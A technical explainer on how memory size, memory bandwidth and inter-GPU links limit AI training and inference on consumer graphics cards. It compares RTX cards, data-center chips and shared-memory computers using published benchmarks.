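Low precision saves less memory in training than one might expect. Schultheis and Alistarh found that FP8 training was faster than BF16 but could take more memory, because the software needs additional buffers to convert and rearrange the numbers. They saw no loss of accuracy. Llama 2 7B solved 36.6 percent of a set of grade-school math problems after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) in FP8, and 35.7 percent after fine-tuning in BF16. They saved memory instead by keeping Adam's averages in 16 bits, which halves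 their size. To prevent small changes from vanishing, the software rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

### Training only a small addition

Fine-tuning can avoid most of the 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so only these matrices need gradients and optimizer state. QLoRA also stores the original weights in four bits each. Both methods limit how much the model can change, and neither is useful for training a model from scratch.

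In *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, Avinash (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 with 8 GB of memory. Full training at 16 bytes per parameter would have needed 24 GB. Three LoRA runs peaked at 6.2, 8.1 and 7.9 GB and processed 500, 628 and 360 tokens per second, respectively. These measurements are evidence that LoRA fine-tuning of a model this size fits on an 8 GB card, which is a very common size.

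The study's other conclusions are weaker. Avinash reports that sequences of 2,048 tokens are feasible in 8 GB, but the token counts imply an average of about 164 per example, so the run with that limit hardly tested the claim. The runs also differ in several settings. The slowest used BF16 and the fastest FP16, but their maximum sequence lengths also differed. The energy figures are calculated from an assumed power draw.

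The speeds are low in any case. On an RTX 5060 Ti, Schultheis and Alistarh trained all the weights of a same-sized model at 3,900 tokens per second in BF16. The 5060 Ti is faster, but by much less than a factor of six, so most of the difference must come from the software and the batches of only one or two sequences.

### Recomputing activations and offloading

Full training of larger models on one card relies on two other techniques. The first is to discard most activations during the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass increases the arithmetic from three units to four, but only three count toward MFU, so even a card running at its rated speed cannot exceed about 75 percent MFU.

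Offloading keeps weights, gradients or optimizer state in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU over PCIe as needed. This can be much slower than keeping them in the GPU's own memory. An RTX 4090 reads its own memory at about 1,000 GB per second, while Yuan and colleagues assume about 26 GB per second in one direction over PCIe 4.0.

Whether this slows the card depends on how many tokens share each copy. A layer with P weights occupies 2P bytes in BF16 and needs 2P operations per token in the forward pass. If the software fetches the next layer while the GPU works on the current one, the copying is hidden as long as

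tokens in the batch ≥ peak FLOP/s ÷ PCIe bandwidth

For an RTX 4090 in BF16, computation takes as long as copying the offloaded weights when a batch has about 6,400 tokens (165.2 trillion FLOP/s divided by 26 billion bytes/s). Training batches easily reach this size. In a single user's chat, the GPU does only one multiply-add with each offloaded weight it receives. If Llama 3 70B runs at four bits on a 24 GB card, at least 11 GB of it must sit in main memory, and copying those 11 GB takes 0.4 seconds for every token. Programs for home use often let the CPU calculate the offloaded layers instead, which avoids the copying, but the CPU is much slower than the GPU.

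### Results on single cards

Schultheis and Alistarh added these techniques one at a time on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. With recomputation and 16-bit averages, the model with 1.5 billion parameters fit in memory at a batch size of two sequences. Moving Adam's averages to main memory raised the batch size to twelve. For the model with three billion parameters, they also had to move the master copy of the weights. For seven billion, they moved the gradients as well, which left only two layers on the card at any time, one in use and one in transit.

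The 7B model then trained at 70 percent MFU in mixed FP8 and BF16. The table lists MFU by model size for the mixed format and for BF16 alone.

| Parameters | RTX 5060 Ti, tokens per second (mixed) | MFU, mixed / BF16 | RTX 4090, tokens per second (mixed) | MFU, mixed / BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16,500 | 70% / 85% | 47,000 | 58% / 73% |
| 1.5 billion | 5,700 | 67% / 78% | 20,000 | 69% / 81% |
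| 3 billion | 3,100 | 69% / 80% | 10,600 | 68% / 80% |
| 7 billion | 1,400 | 70% / 79% | 4,300 | 61% / 71% |
| 14 billion | did not run | | 2,000 | 55% / 59% |

These figures are high even by data center standards. The 79 percent for the 7B model in BF16 is slightly above the ceiling for full recomputation, so the software probably repeated only part of the work or the card ran above its rated clock. The cheaper card does better on the larger models because it has the same PCIe bandwidth as the 4090 but about a third of its arithmetic speed, so it needs only about 2,100 tokens per batch to hide the copying.

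The result also does not depend entirely on custom software. The widely used program LLaMA-Factory trained the 14B model in BF16 on the RTX 4090 at 1,200 tokens per second, compared with 1,300 for LLMQ. LLMQ was considerably faster on the small models.

Even a run with a high MFU reaches only a modest share of the advertised speed. The 7B model uses 43 billion operations per token, so 4,300 tokens per second on the RTX 4090 is 185 TFLOP/s. This exceeds the card's BF16 peak because the run uses FP8, but it is only 14 percent of the card's highest rating, 1,321 TFLOP/s.

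The main obstacle is the computer's main memory rather than the graphics card. Training the 7B model on the RTX 5060 Ti took about 54 GB of main memory: 42 GB for optimizer state, 7 GB for the 8-bit copy of the weights and 5 GB for activations. These figures don't list gradients separately, so the real need may be higher. Only about 5 percent of computers in September's Steam survey had 60 GB or more, and the most common amount in November was 16 GB, at 41 percent. A solid-state disk could hold the overflow, but it is much slower than main memory, so copying would no longer fully overlap with computation and would add to training time.

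Yuan and colleagues trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020. Their program, MegaTrain, keeps all persistent data in main memory, sends layers through the GPU one after another and runs the optimizer on the CPU. It reached 30.2 TFLOP/s, or 341 tokens per second. DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3, an established offloading system, ran out of memory on the same task.

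MegaTrain's result of about 30 TFLOP/s is 42 percent of the gaming card's 71 TFLOP/s peak for BF16 training. MegaTrain lists the peak as 142 TFLOP/s, which would make the result 21 percent, but that is the dense rate for FP16 with FP16 accumulation. Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half that rate for BF16 training. On an A100, which has no such limit, the same program reached 122 of 312 TFLOP/s, or 39 percent, with a 14B model. The old gaming card therefore used about the same share of its available compute as the data-center card.

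MegaTrain reported using 104 GB of main memory for this run. That is about 7 bytes per parameter, well below the 12 bytes in the paper's own accounting, so a safe estimate would be higher. Almost no consumer computers have even 104 GB, since only 0.5 percent of Steam computers have more than 64 GB.

### Splitting a model across cards

Several cards can divide a model between them. Each card can hold some of the layers and pass its results to the next. Alternatively, each card can process its own share of the batch but store only part of the optimizer state. With four cards, this second method reduces the memory needed on each card from 16 bytes per parameter to 7, and Schultheis and Alistarh note that it adds no traffic compared with ordinary multi-card training. Using four RTX 4090s and main memory, they could train a model with 32 billion parameters. Dividing the weights as well saves more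 memory but requires the cards to exchange them continually.

### What memory rules out and what it slows

On a single consumer machine, memory rules out training models with many tens of billions of parameters. Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200, but the server had 1.5 TB of main memory. Ordinary desktop computers accept at most about 256 GB, which would hold about 33 billion parameters at the 7.7 bytes per parameter that LLMQ uses. The typical 16 GB would hold two billion, even if the operating system used none of it.

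Below that limit, a well-equipped computer loses a moderate amount of speed. On the RTX 4090, MFU in BF16 fell from 80 percent for the 3B model to 59 percent for the 14B model, so each operation took about a third longer. Training time is the harder constraint. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, or 140 billion for a 7B model, which the RTX 5060 Ti would need more than three years to process. The same card could fine-tune that model on ten million tokens in two hours.

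Text generation is more sensitive to a shortage of memory. A model that fits on the card after quantization runs without any copying, but one that is somewhat too large may be too slow for conversation. For one user, an 8 GB card can in practice hold a model of about 8 to 12 billion weights at four bits, since the cache and the display also need memory. The same card can serve many users only with smaller models or short conversations. For example, Llama 3 8B at four bits leaves 4 GB, enough for seven caches of 4,096 tokens.

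## How memory bandwidth limits the speed of text generation

Even when a model fits in a graphics card's memory, most of the card's arithmetic units can sit idle during text generation. To generate each token for a single user, the card reads every weight the model uses but performs only two operations with each, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

### One token for one user

The RTX 5090 reads its memory at up to 1,792 GB per second. With 8-bit weights, that is 1,792 billion weights per second, and at two operations per weight, this comes to 3.6 TFLOP/s. The card's FP8 peak with FP32 accumulation is 419 TFLOP/s, so a single user generating text can use at most 0.86 percent of it. With 16-bit weights, both the number of weights read per second and the peak are halved, so the percentage stays the same.

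The size of the model makes no difference to this share. It does determine how fast the text appears:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with eight billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 GB. The RTX 5090 has to read all the weights for each token, so it can generate at most 224 tokens per second. This limit falls slowly as the text grows, because the card also has to read the key-value cache.

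In *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU*, Elibol, Roesch and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, whose four billion 16-bit weights take up the same number of bytes. On an RTX 5090, their own inference program generated 171 tokens per second, compared with 164 for vLLM and 166 for SGLang, another widely used program. In answers of 8,192 tokens, all three reached between 73 and 75 percent of the limit, so the calculation predicts real speeds fairly well. At 171 tokens per second, the card performs 1.4 TFLOP/s, or 0.65 percent of its 16-bit peak.

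A data-center chip serving one user makes no better use of its compute. On a B200, the same program generated 82 tokens per second with a 32-billion-weight model. That was about two-thirds of the speed the chip's memory bandwidth allows, but it used only 0.2 percent of the chip's peak BF16 FLOP/s.

Fast memory can also be harder to use fully. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran a model with seven billion weights for one user on four data-center cards. The L4, a small card that reads only 300 GB per second, reached 81 percent of its bandwidth limit, while the H100 reached only 27 percent. Chen attributes the gap to the time the CPU takes to start each kernel, one of the many small programs needed to produce a token (437 for Qwen3-4B). This delay matters more on a chip that finishes each kernel sooner. Recording the whole sequence of kernels once and replaying it made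 the H100 26 percent faster and the L4 only 3 percent faster.

That only partly supports Chen's explanation, since a 26 percent gain raises the H100 from 27 to about 34 percent of its limit. Chen also ran the models in PyTorch, a general-purpose library, instead of a dedicated inference program. The B200 did much better with a larger model and specialized software, which suggests that much of the H100's loss was avoidable.

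Quantization speeds up generation by reducing the number of bytes to read, provided the software handles the compressed weights well. On the L4, Chen measured 62 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the time was 59, 45 or 17 milliseconds, depending on how the weights were stored. Only the last is close to the fourfold speedup that the smaller weights should allow. Four-bit weights also raise the maximum compute rate that memory bandwidth allows, to 7.2 TFLOP/s on an RTX 5090, but that is only 3.4 percent of the card's BF16 peak.

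### Many users at once

Batching lets a card use a larger share of its peak FLOP/s. If we ignore the key-value caches, an RTX 5090 needs a batch of about 117 sequences before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights in 8-bit or 16-bit formats, and about 234 in FP4.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) measured the effect with Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 on one RTX 5090. The last two columns are calculated using the model's 8.2 billion weights and the card's dense FP4 peak of 1,676 TFLOP/s.

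| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each | Arithmetic for the answers (TFLOP/s) | Share of FP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,677 | 84 | 44 | 2.6% |
| 64 | 4,678 | 73 | 77 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 6,894 | 54 | 113 | 6.7% |

The prompts in this test were about as long as the answers, so the card did roughly twice as much arithmetic as the table shows, or about 13 percent of its peak in the last row. Bandwidth would limit a single user of this model to about 440 tokens per second. Serving 128 users therefore produced more than 15 times as much text per second as serving one could, and each user still received it faster than anyone reads.

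The gains shrink as the batch grows. Going from 64 to 128 requests added only 47 percent, partly because the card also had twice as many key-value caches to read. Long conversations reduce the gains further. An RTX 5090 running Llama 3 8B at 16 bits has enough memory for 29 conversations of 4,096 tokens. To add one token to each, the card reads 16 GB of weights and almost as much cache, which takes about 18 milliseconds. Even with perfect software, it would reach 26 TFLOP/s, or 13 percent of its BF16 peak. An H100 has enough memory for 119 such conversations but would reach only 8 percent of its peak, because it would spend most of its time reading caches and its peak is higher.

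On smaller cards, memory often runs out before the batch is large enough to help. Knoop and Holtmann sent requests with prompts of about 2,000 tokens to a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. The card produced 409 tokens per second with 32 requests and 411 with 64, while the wait for the first token rose from 10 to 37 seconds. Each active request received 19.5 tokens per second in both tests, which implies the card was processing about 21 requests at a time while the rest queued. The caches for 21 such requests take 7 to 8 GB, roughly what a card of this size has left after loading the model. In the same comparison, an RTX 5090 went from 1,304 to 1,683 tokens per second.

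A person chatting at home seldom has several requests to batch. The tokens of one answer cannot share a reading of the weights, because the model has to generate each token before it can start on the next. Chen points out that robots and cars have the same problem, since they generate tokens for a single camera feed or passenger. But someone summarizing a thousand documents or running a dozen AI agents in parallel does have a large batch.

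Speculative decoding creates a small batch from a single answer. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those consistent with its own predictions. LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025) reports speedups of up to twofold on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia. Without speculative decoding, generating a single answer uses only a fraction of a percent of the arithmetic units' capacity, so doubling the speed still leaves nearly all of that capacity idle.

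The utilization figures from GPU monitoring tools can obscure this. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the H100 with faster memory. Its tensor cores process tokens in blocks of at least 64 and fill the empty places with padding. With a batch of 32, the usual counter showed the chip 72 percent busy during matrix multiplication, although half of each block was padding. At that batch size, the memory can supply weights fast enough for only about 15 percent of the chip's peak speed. With one to eight sequences, real tokens filled 1.6 to 12.5 percent of each block.

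### Reading the prompt

Prompt processing uses far more of the hardware's compute than text generation does. On the same RTX 5090 and model, the program that generated 171 tokens per second read a prompt of 8,192 tokens in 0.32 seconds, or 25,700 tokens per second. Elibol and colleagues do not convert this into FLOP/s, but at two operations per weight for each token, it comes to about 206 TFLOP/s, 98 percent of the card's rated speed for FP16 with FP32 accumulation. This estimate leaves out the operations in the attention step, so the card probably ran above its official clock rate. vLLM and SGLang took longer, reaching 77 and 72 percent by the same calculation.

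Within the same conversation, a gaming card can therefore run near its peak while processing the prompt and below 1 percent of it while generating the answer. Its average depends on the lengths of both. At these speeds, a 500-token prompt takes 0.02 seconds and a 500-token answer takes 2.9 seconds, so the card averages 1.3 percent of its peak. With an 8,192-token document and a 100-token summary, the average rises to 35 percent.

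Later questions about the same document bring the average down again, because the software keeps the key-value cache and the card only has to process the new text. Siavashi and colleagues found that matrix multiplications kept the H100 92 percent busy on average when it processed a prompt for the first time, but only 8 to 11 percent busy when almost all of a 2,048-token prompt was already cached. Caching is still worthwhile despite the lower utilization, because it saves the chip nearly all of the work.

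### Mixture-of-experts models

A single user gets text much faster from a mixture-of-experts model than from an ordinary model of the same size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses only about three billion per token. The card reads about a tenth of the weights and does about a tenth of the arithmetic, so the number of operations per byte does not change and the arithmetic units are idle for the same share of the time.

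Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less than dense models because different tokens need different experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and sends every token to eight of them. If the choices were random, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 112 experts per layer, and each of those would process only 2.3 tokens on average. An RTX 5090 needs 117 tokens per expert to reach its peak FLOP/s, which would require a batch of nearly 1,900 tokens. Data centers can serve enough users of one model to fill a batch that large, but a single gaming card has too few users and too little memory.

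Knoop and Holtmann's tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, show how much memory affects generation speed. With 32 requests, an RTX 5090 generated 3,305 tokens per second, almost seven times the RTX 5060 Ti's 488. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the RTX 5090 was about twice as fast. Doubling the requests for GPT-OSS-20B raised the RTX 5090's speed to 4,844 tokens per second but left the RTX 5060 Ti's at 488, presumably because the model's experts took up most of that card's 16 GB of memory.

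### Are consumer cards short of bandwidth?

An RTX 5090 has more memory bandwidth for each unit of peak arithmetic than an H100. The H100 reads its memory almost twice as fast, but it has 4.7 times the BF16 peak. People often attribute the poor performance of gaming cards in AI to slow memory, which is correct in terms of absolute bandwidth but not bandwidth relative to peak arithmetic. The table divides each chip's peak speed by its bandwidth, using NVIDIA's specifications for the gaming cards. A chip with a lower result needs fewer operations per byte to reach its peak.

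| Chip | Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 71.2 | 936 | 76 |
| RTX 5070 | 61.7 | 672 | 92 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 1,792 | 117 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 1,008 | 164 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 7,680 | 293 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 295 |

All four gaming cards have more memory bandwidth relative to their peak compute than the data-center chips. Enough RTX 5090s to match the BF16 peak of one H100 would together have 2.5 times the H100's bandwidth. With one user and 16-bit weights, an RTX 5090 can use at most 0.86 percent of its peak, and an H100 at most 0.34 percent.

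Part of this advantage comes from Nvidia's limit on FP32 accumulation, which halves the gaming cards' BF16 peak but doesn't reduce their memory bandwidth. Without the limit, the RTX 5090 would need 234 operations per byte, much closer to the H100. The comparison also changes with precision. In FP4, the RTX 5090 needs 935 operations per byte, which is more than the H100 needs in FP8 (591) but fewer than the B200 needs in FP4 (1,172). Someone who uses the advertised 3,352 TFLOP/s would instead get 1,871 operations per byte, and may well conclude that the card has far too little bandwidth for its compute.

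The larger loss comes from using a card to serve only one person, which would leave an H100 just as idle. Cloud companies avoid this by batching requests from many customers, and they have enough memory to hold larger batches.

The same calculation gives similar results for laptops. The laptop version of the RTX 4060 has a BF16 peak of about 29 TFLOP/s at its highest clock rate and a memory bandwidth of 256 GB per second, so it needs to perform 114 operations per byte read to reach that peak. A thin laptop without a graphics card typically reads its memory at about 136 GB per second. If it has an NPU rated at 40 trillion INT8 operations per second, the NPU needs to perform nearly 300 operations per byte to reach its rated speed.

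High-end phones read their memory at roughly 70 GB per second. A phone with a peak of 5 TFLOP/s therefore needs about 70 operations per byte to reach that peak, fewer than any card in the table. For an NPU rated at 40 trillion operations per second, however, the figure is close to 600. With a model of three billion four-bit weights, the phone can generate at most about 45 tokens per second, which uses about 5 percent of the 5 TFLOP/s.

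### Computers with large shared memory

Some desktop and laptop computers let the CPU and GPU share one large memory. These computers can hold models too large for any gaming card, but they read the models from memory slowly. The last column shows the bandwidth limit on generation speed for one user of Llama 3 70B at 8 bits per weight.

| Computer or chip | Largest memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read all of it once | Llama 3 70B, tokens per second |
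|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 0.02 s | does not fit |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 | 0.47 s | 3.9 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 | 0.50 s | 3.7 |
| Apple M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 | 0.63 s | 11.7 |

LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, measured 2.7 tokens per second with a 70B model on the DGX Spark, about 70 percent of the bandwidth limit. With Llama 3.1 8B in FP8, the device generated 20.5 tokens per second for one user and 368 in total for a batch of 32. Throughput therefore rose 18-fold with a batch 32 times as large, which is less than the linear scaling the review claims. The large memory still helps with batching because it can hold many caches.

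Faster arithmetic did not speed up text generation for a single user in Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*. The DGX Spark and an Apple Mac Mini with the M4 Pro chip both generated about 45 tokens per second with GPT-OSS-20B. The Spark's GPU is many times faster at matrix multiplication, but the two computers have the same memory bandwidth. The faster GPU does speed up prompt processing and training.

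Mixture-of-experts models, which suit gaming cards poorly, work well on devices with large but slow memory. LMSYS got 49.7 tokens per second from GPT-OSS-20B on the DGX Spark, more than twice the speed of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, partly because most of GPT-OSS-20B's weights are stored in four bits. At four bits, DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 336 GB, which fits in the memory of the largest M3 Ultra. It uses only 37 billion weights per token, so bandwidth would limit it to about 44 tokens per second.

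Slow memory can also limit the speed of training. Schultheis and Alistarh trained models on the DGX Spark with LLMQ, the program that reached about 70 percent MFU on an RTX 5060 Ti in mixed FP8 and BF16.

| Parameters | Tokens per second (mixed) | MFU, mixed | MFU, BF16 | Speedup from FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17,000 | 28% | 44% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 7,000 | 33% | 53% | 8% |
| 3 billion | 4,400 | 39% | 57% | 22% |
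| 7 billion | 2,400 | 47% | 63% | 41% |

Matrix multiplication does enough operations per byte to run well on the Spark, but the steps between multiplications do too few. On a gaming card, these steps use the card's own fast memory, and LLMQ fetches data offloaded to slower main memory before it is needed. The Spark has only one shared memory, so these steps run at that memory's speed unless their data fits in the cache. FP8 does not speed them up, and converting numbers to FP8 adds memory traffic. This explains why the smallest model gained nothing from FP8, and why MFU rose with model size, because matrix multiplication took up more of the time in larger models.

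The Spark also had a lower MFU than the RTX 5060 Ti in BF16. Schultheis and Alistarh suspect that a power limit keeps it from reaching its advertised speed, but the evidence for this is weaker. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* reports 99.8 TFLOP/s for BF16 matrix multiplication, which is 80 percent of the roughly 125 TFLOP/s peak implied by Nvidia's FP4 rating. That share is normal for a GPU. A short test might not reveal a power limit that appears in long training runs, but slow memory alone could account for much of the shortfall. The Spark still trained the 7B model 1.7 times as fast as the RTX 5060 Ti, and did so without offloading.

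## Links between GPUs in one machine and the removal of NVLink

Several GPUs can share a job that is too large or too slow to run on one, but they must exchange data as they work. Data-center GPUs exchange it over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips. Current gaming cards have only PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a computer's processor and its cards. PCIe is much slower, and Nvidia's driver slows it further by blocking direct transfers between gaming cards. How much speed the cards lose depends largely on how the software divides the work.

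### What GPUs exchange when they share a job

In data parallelism, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. Each GPU computes different gradients, so the GPUs must sum them before the optimizer can update the weights. They do this once per training step, however many tokens the step covers.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. The GPUs exchange only the activations at the boundaries between these groups during the forward pass, and the gradients of those activations during the backward pass.

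Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across the GPUs, so every GPU computes part of every layer. The GPUs have to combine their partial results before continuing, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Suppose four GPUs train Llama 3 8B in steps of 500,000 tokens. Each of the model's 32 layers outputs 4,096 numbers per token, or 8 KB at 16 bits. The table shows how much data one GPU sends per step. The last column assumes 64 GB per second, the top speed of PCIe 5.0 in one direction.

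| Method | What the GPU sends | Data per step | Time at 64 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients and updated weights, once per step | 24 GB | 0.4 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and gradients at the boundaries | 8 GB | 0.1 s |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, four times per layer | 790 GB | 12 s |

Four RTX 5090s running at their BF16 peak would need 29 seconds for the arithmetic in this step. Data and pipeline parallelism add very little time. Tensor parallelism could add 12 seconds, and software has trouble hiding this delay because the next operation needs the combined result. The delay from exchanging gradients is easier to hide, since the GPUs can exchange one layer's gradients while they compute another's.

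Tensor parallelism therefore needs by far the fastest link. The simplest form of data parallelism can use a much slower one, but it would not work in this example because each GPU would need about 128 GB of memory to train an eight-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter. Dividing the weights as well as the optimizer state among the GPUs saves memory, but the GPUs then have to exchange weights in both the forward and the backward pass.

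Communication between GPUs can take most of the running time. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which DeepSpeed, which can divide models across GPUs, spent about 70 percent of its time on communication when running on consumer cards. In the paper's own tests, tensor parallelism over PCIe was too slow to be practical.

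### Why Nvidia removed NVLink from gaming cards

The RTX 3090, from 2020, was one of the last gaming cards with NVLink. According to NVIDIA's architecture paper for the card's chip, a bridge between two cards carried 56.25 GB per second in each direction, or 112.5 GB per second in total. The bridge could not join three or four cards. According to Wilson's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 4090 PCB Shows Left Out NVIDIA NVLINK Traces*, only the RTX 3090 and the RTX 3090 Ti had the connector in that generation.

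Gaming cards never had the kind of NVLink found in data centers. The RTX 3090's NVLink bridge was less than twice as fast as its PCIe 4.0 connection, which provides 64 GB per second in both directions combined. The A100, released the same year, had 600 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth, more than five times as much as the RTX 3090, and servers could connect eight of them this way.

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in 2022 without an NVLink connector, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave reporters two reasons on a call. According to TechPowerUp's account, he said Nvidia needed the chip's input and output area for something else and used it to "cram in as much AI processing as we could". His second reason was that the new generation, Ada, had PCIe 5.0. Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090* quotes him as saying that peer-to-peer transfers over PCIe 5.0 would be "sufficiently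 fast" and a better trade-off.

The second reason was wrong. When TechPowerUp asked Nvidia to confirm it, the company answered that Ada does not support PCIe 5.0 and uses only the power connector introduced with that standard. Nvidia added that PCIe 4.0 offers "plenty of bandwidth for graphics usages today". That may well be true, but it does not cover AI. The RTX 4090 had more than twice the BF16 speed of the RTX 3090 but the same 64 GB per second of PCIe bandwidth, and it had no NVLink.

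The evidence for the first reason is better. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* reports that the RTX 4090's chip has no NVLink circuits, and that the professional RTX 6000, which uses the same chip, also lost NVLink. If Nvidia had only wanted to move buyers from gaming cards to professional ones, it could have kept the circuits and disabled them on the gaming card, much as it halves the speed of FP32 accumulation there. In the developer-forum thread *RTX A6000 ADA*, a scientist who had trained models on two older professional cards with an NVLink bridge complained that the new generation offered no way to pool two cards' memory.

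Many people suspected that Nvidia also removed NVLink to get AI customers to buy more expensive hardware. Wilson lists this as one possible reason, alongside the lack of games that use several cards, but offers no evidence for it. The circumstantial evidence is that after 2022, a buyer who needed NVLink in a new Nvidia GPU had to choose a data-center product such as the H100. Nvidia could have wanted both to save space and to protect data-center sales. Huang did not say how much area the change freed, so it is hard to judge whether space alone would have justified it.

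A Gigabyte version of the RTX 4090 added to the speculation because its circuit board had an empty place for NVLink contacts. According to Tom's Hardware, the RTX 4090's chip fits the same pins as the RTX 3090's, so Gigabyte may have reused an old board design. Nvidia may also have told Gigabyte too late that it was removing NVLink. Neither possibility explains why Nvidia dropped the feature.

The RTX 5090 added PCIe 5.0 in 2025, but not NVLink. The Hot Chips slides *RTX 5090* (Blackstein, 2025) show NVLink only on the data-center version of the Blackwell design. The professional RTX PRO 6000 also lacks NVLink.

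### Bandwidth in proportion to arithmetic

Manufacturers usually quote a link's bandwidth as the sum of both directions, so a GPU can send at only half the stated rate. By this measure, NVLink carries 900 GB per second on the H100 and 1,800 GB per second on the B200, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia NVLink Fusion delivers 14x more bandwidth than PCIe Gen5*. These figures are 14 times the link bandwidth of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, respectively.

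However, a slower chip needs less data per second to stay busy, so the last column of the table divides each GPU's bandwidth by its arithmetic speed.

| GPU and link | Two-way bandwidth (GB/s) | Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | GB/s per TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, NVLink (two cards only) | 112.5 | 71.2 | 1.58 |
| RTX 4090, PCIe 4.0 | 64 | 165.2 | 0.39 |
| RTX 5090, PCIe 5.0 | 128 | 209.5 | 0.61 |
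| RTX PRO 6000, PCIe 5.0 | 128 | 503.8 | 0.25 |
| A100, NVLink | 600 | 312 | 1.92 |
| H100, NVLink | 900 | 989 | 0.91 |
| B200, NVLink | 1,800 | 2,250 | 0.80 |

The H100 has 14 times the interconnect bandwidth of the RTX 4090, but only 2.3 times as much per TFLOP/s. Its advantage over the RTX 5090 falls from 7 times to 1.5 times when measured per TFLOP/s, and the B200's falls from 14 times to 1.3 times. The RTX 5090 has more than twice as much bandwidth per TFLOP/s as the RTX PRO 6000 because the limit on FP32 accumulation reduces the RTX 5090's compute. Without that limit, the H100 would have three times as much bandwidth per TFLOP/s as the RTX 5090.

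In the Llama 3 8B example, four H100s using tensor parallelism would spend 1.7 seconds per step exchanging data, against 6.1 seconds on arithmetic. Communication time is 29 percent of arithmetic time, compared with 43 percent for the RTX 5090s. In theory, then, the loss of NVLink looks fairly modest.

The comparison still understates the gaming cards' disadvantage. Matching the BF16 peak of eight H100s takes 38 RTX 5090s, which do not fit in one machine, so much of their traffic crosses a network that is slower than PCIe. In an H100 server, switches let every GPU use its full NVLink bandwidth with any other, while gaming cards share the capacity of the processor that connects them. A gaming card's PCIe connection also carries any weights or optimizer state that the software has offloaded to main memory. An ordinary desktop processor typically has only 16 PCIe lanes for graphics cards, so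 if a second card takes half of them, each card gets half the bandwidth in the table.

### The block on peer-to-peer transfer

PCIe allows one GPU to write directly into another's memory, but Nvidia's driver does not permit this peer-to-peer transfer on recent gaming cards. Instead, the first card has to copy the data into the computer's main memory, and the second card then copies it from there.

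Huang had presented peer-to-peer transfer as the replacement for NVLink, but the RTX 4090 did not support it, although the driver at first reported that it did. Users in the thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* found that programs froze on some computers, or that the data arrived as zeros. Nvidia replied in the thread that the RTX 4090 does not support peer-to-peer transfer and that future drivers would stop reporting that it did. A reply in Nvidia's name in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* says that the RTX 50 series does not support it either, but that professional and data-center GPUs do.

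Luo, Cui and colleagues, who trained the two-billion-parameter model Puro-2B on RTX 5090s, measured the effect of the restriction by comparing their servers with it in place and with a modified driver that removes it.

| Measurement on RTX 5090s | With the block | With peer-to-peer transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Two cards, both directions together | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
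| Delay before data arrives | 14.3 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Adding up gradients, four cards on one processor | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s |
| Adding up gradients, eight cards on two processors | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |

With the block, two RTX 5090s exchange data at 32 GB per second, a quarter of the 128 GB per second that PCIe 5.0 provides. This is 0.15 GB per second for each TFLOP/s of BF16 peak, a sixth of the H100's figure. Without the block, it would be two-thirds of the H100's figure. The block therefore lowers the RTX 5090's bandwidth relative to its compute more than the use of PCIe instead of NVLink does.

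At the measured rates for four cards, the 790 GB of tensor-parallel traffic in the earlier example would take 48 seconds with the block and 17 seconds without it. The arithmetic takes 29 seconds, so with the block the cards would spend more time exchanging data than computing. The 24 GB of data-parallel traffic would take 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5 seconds, which hardly matters.

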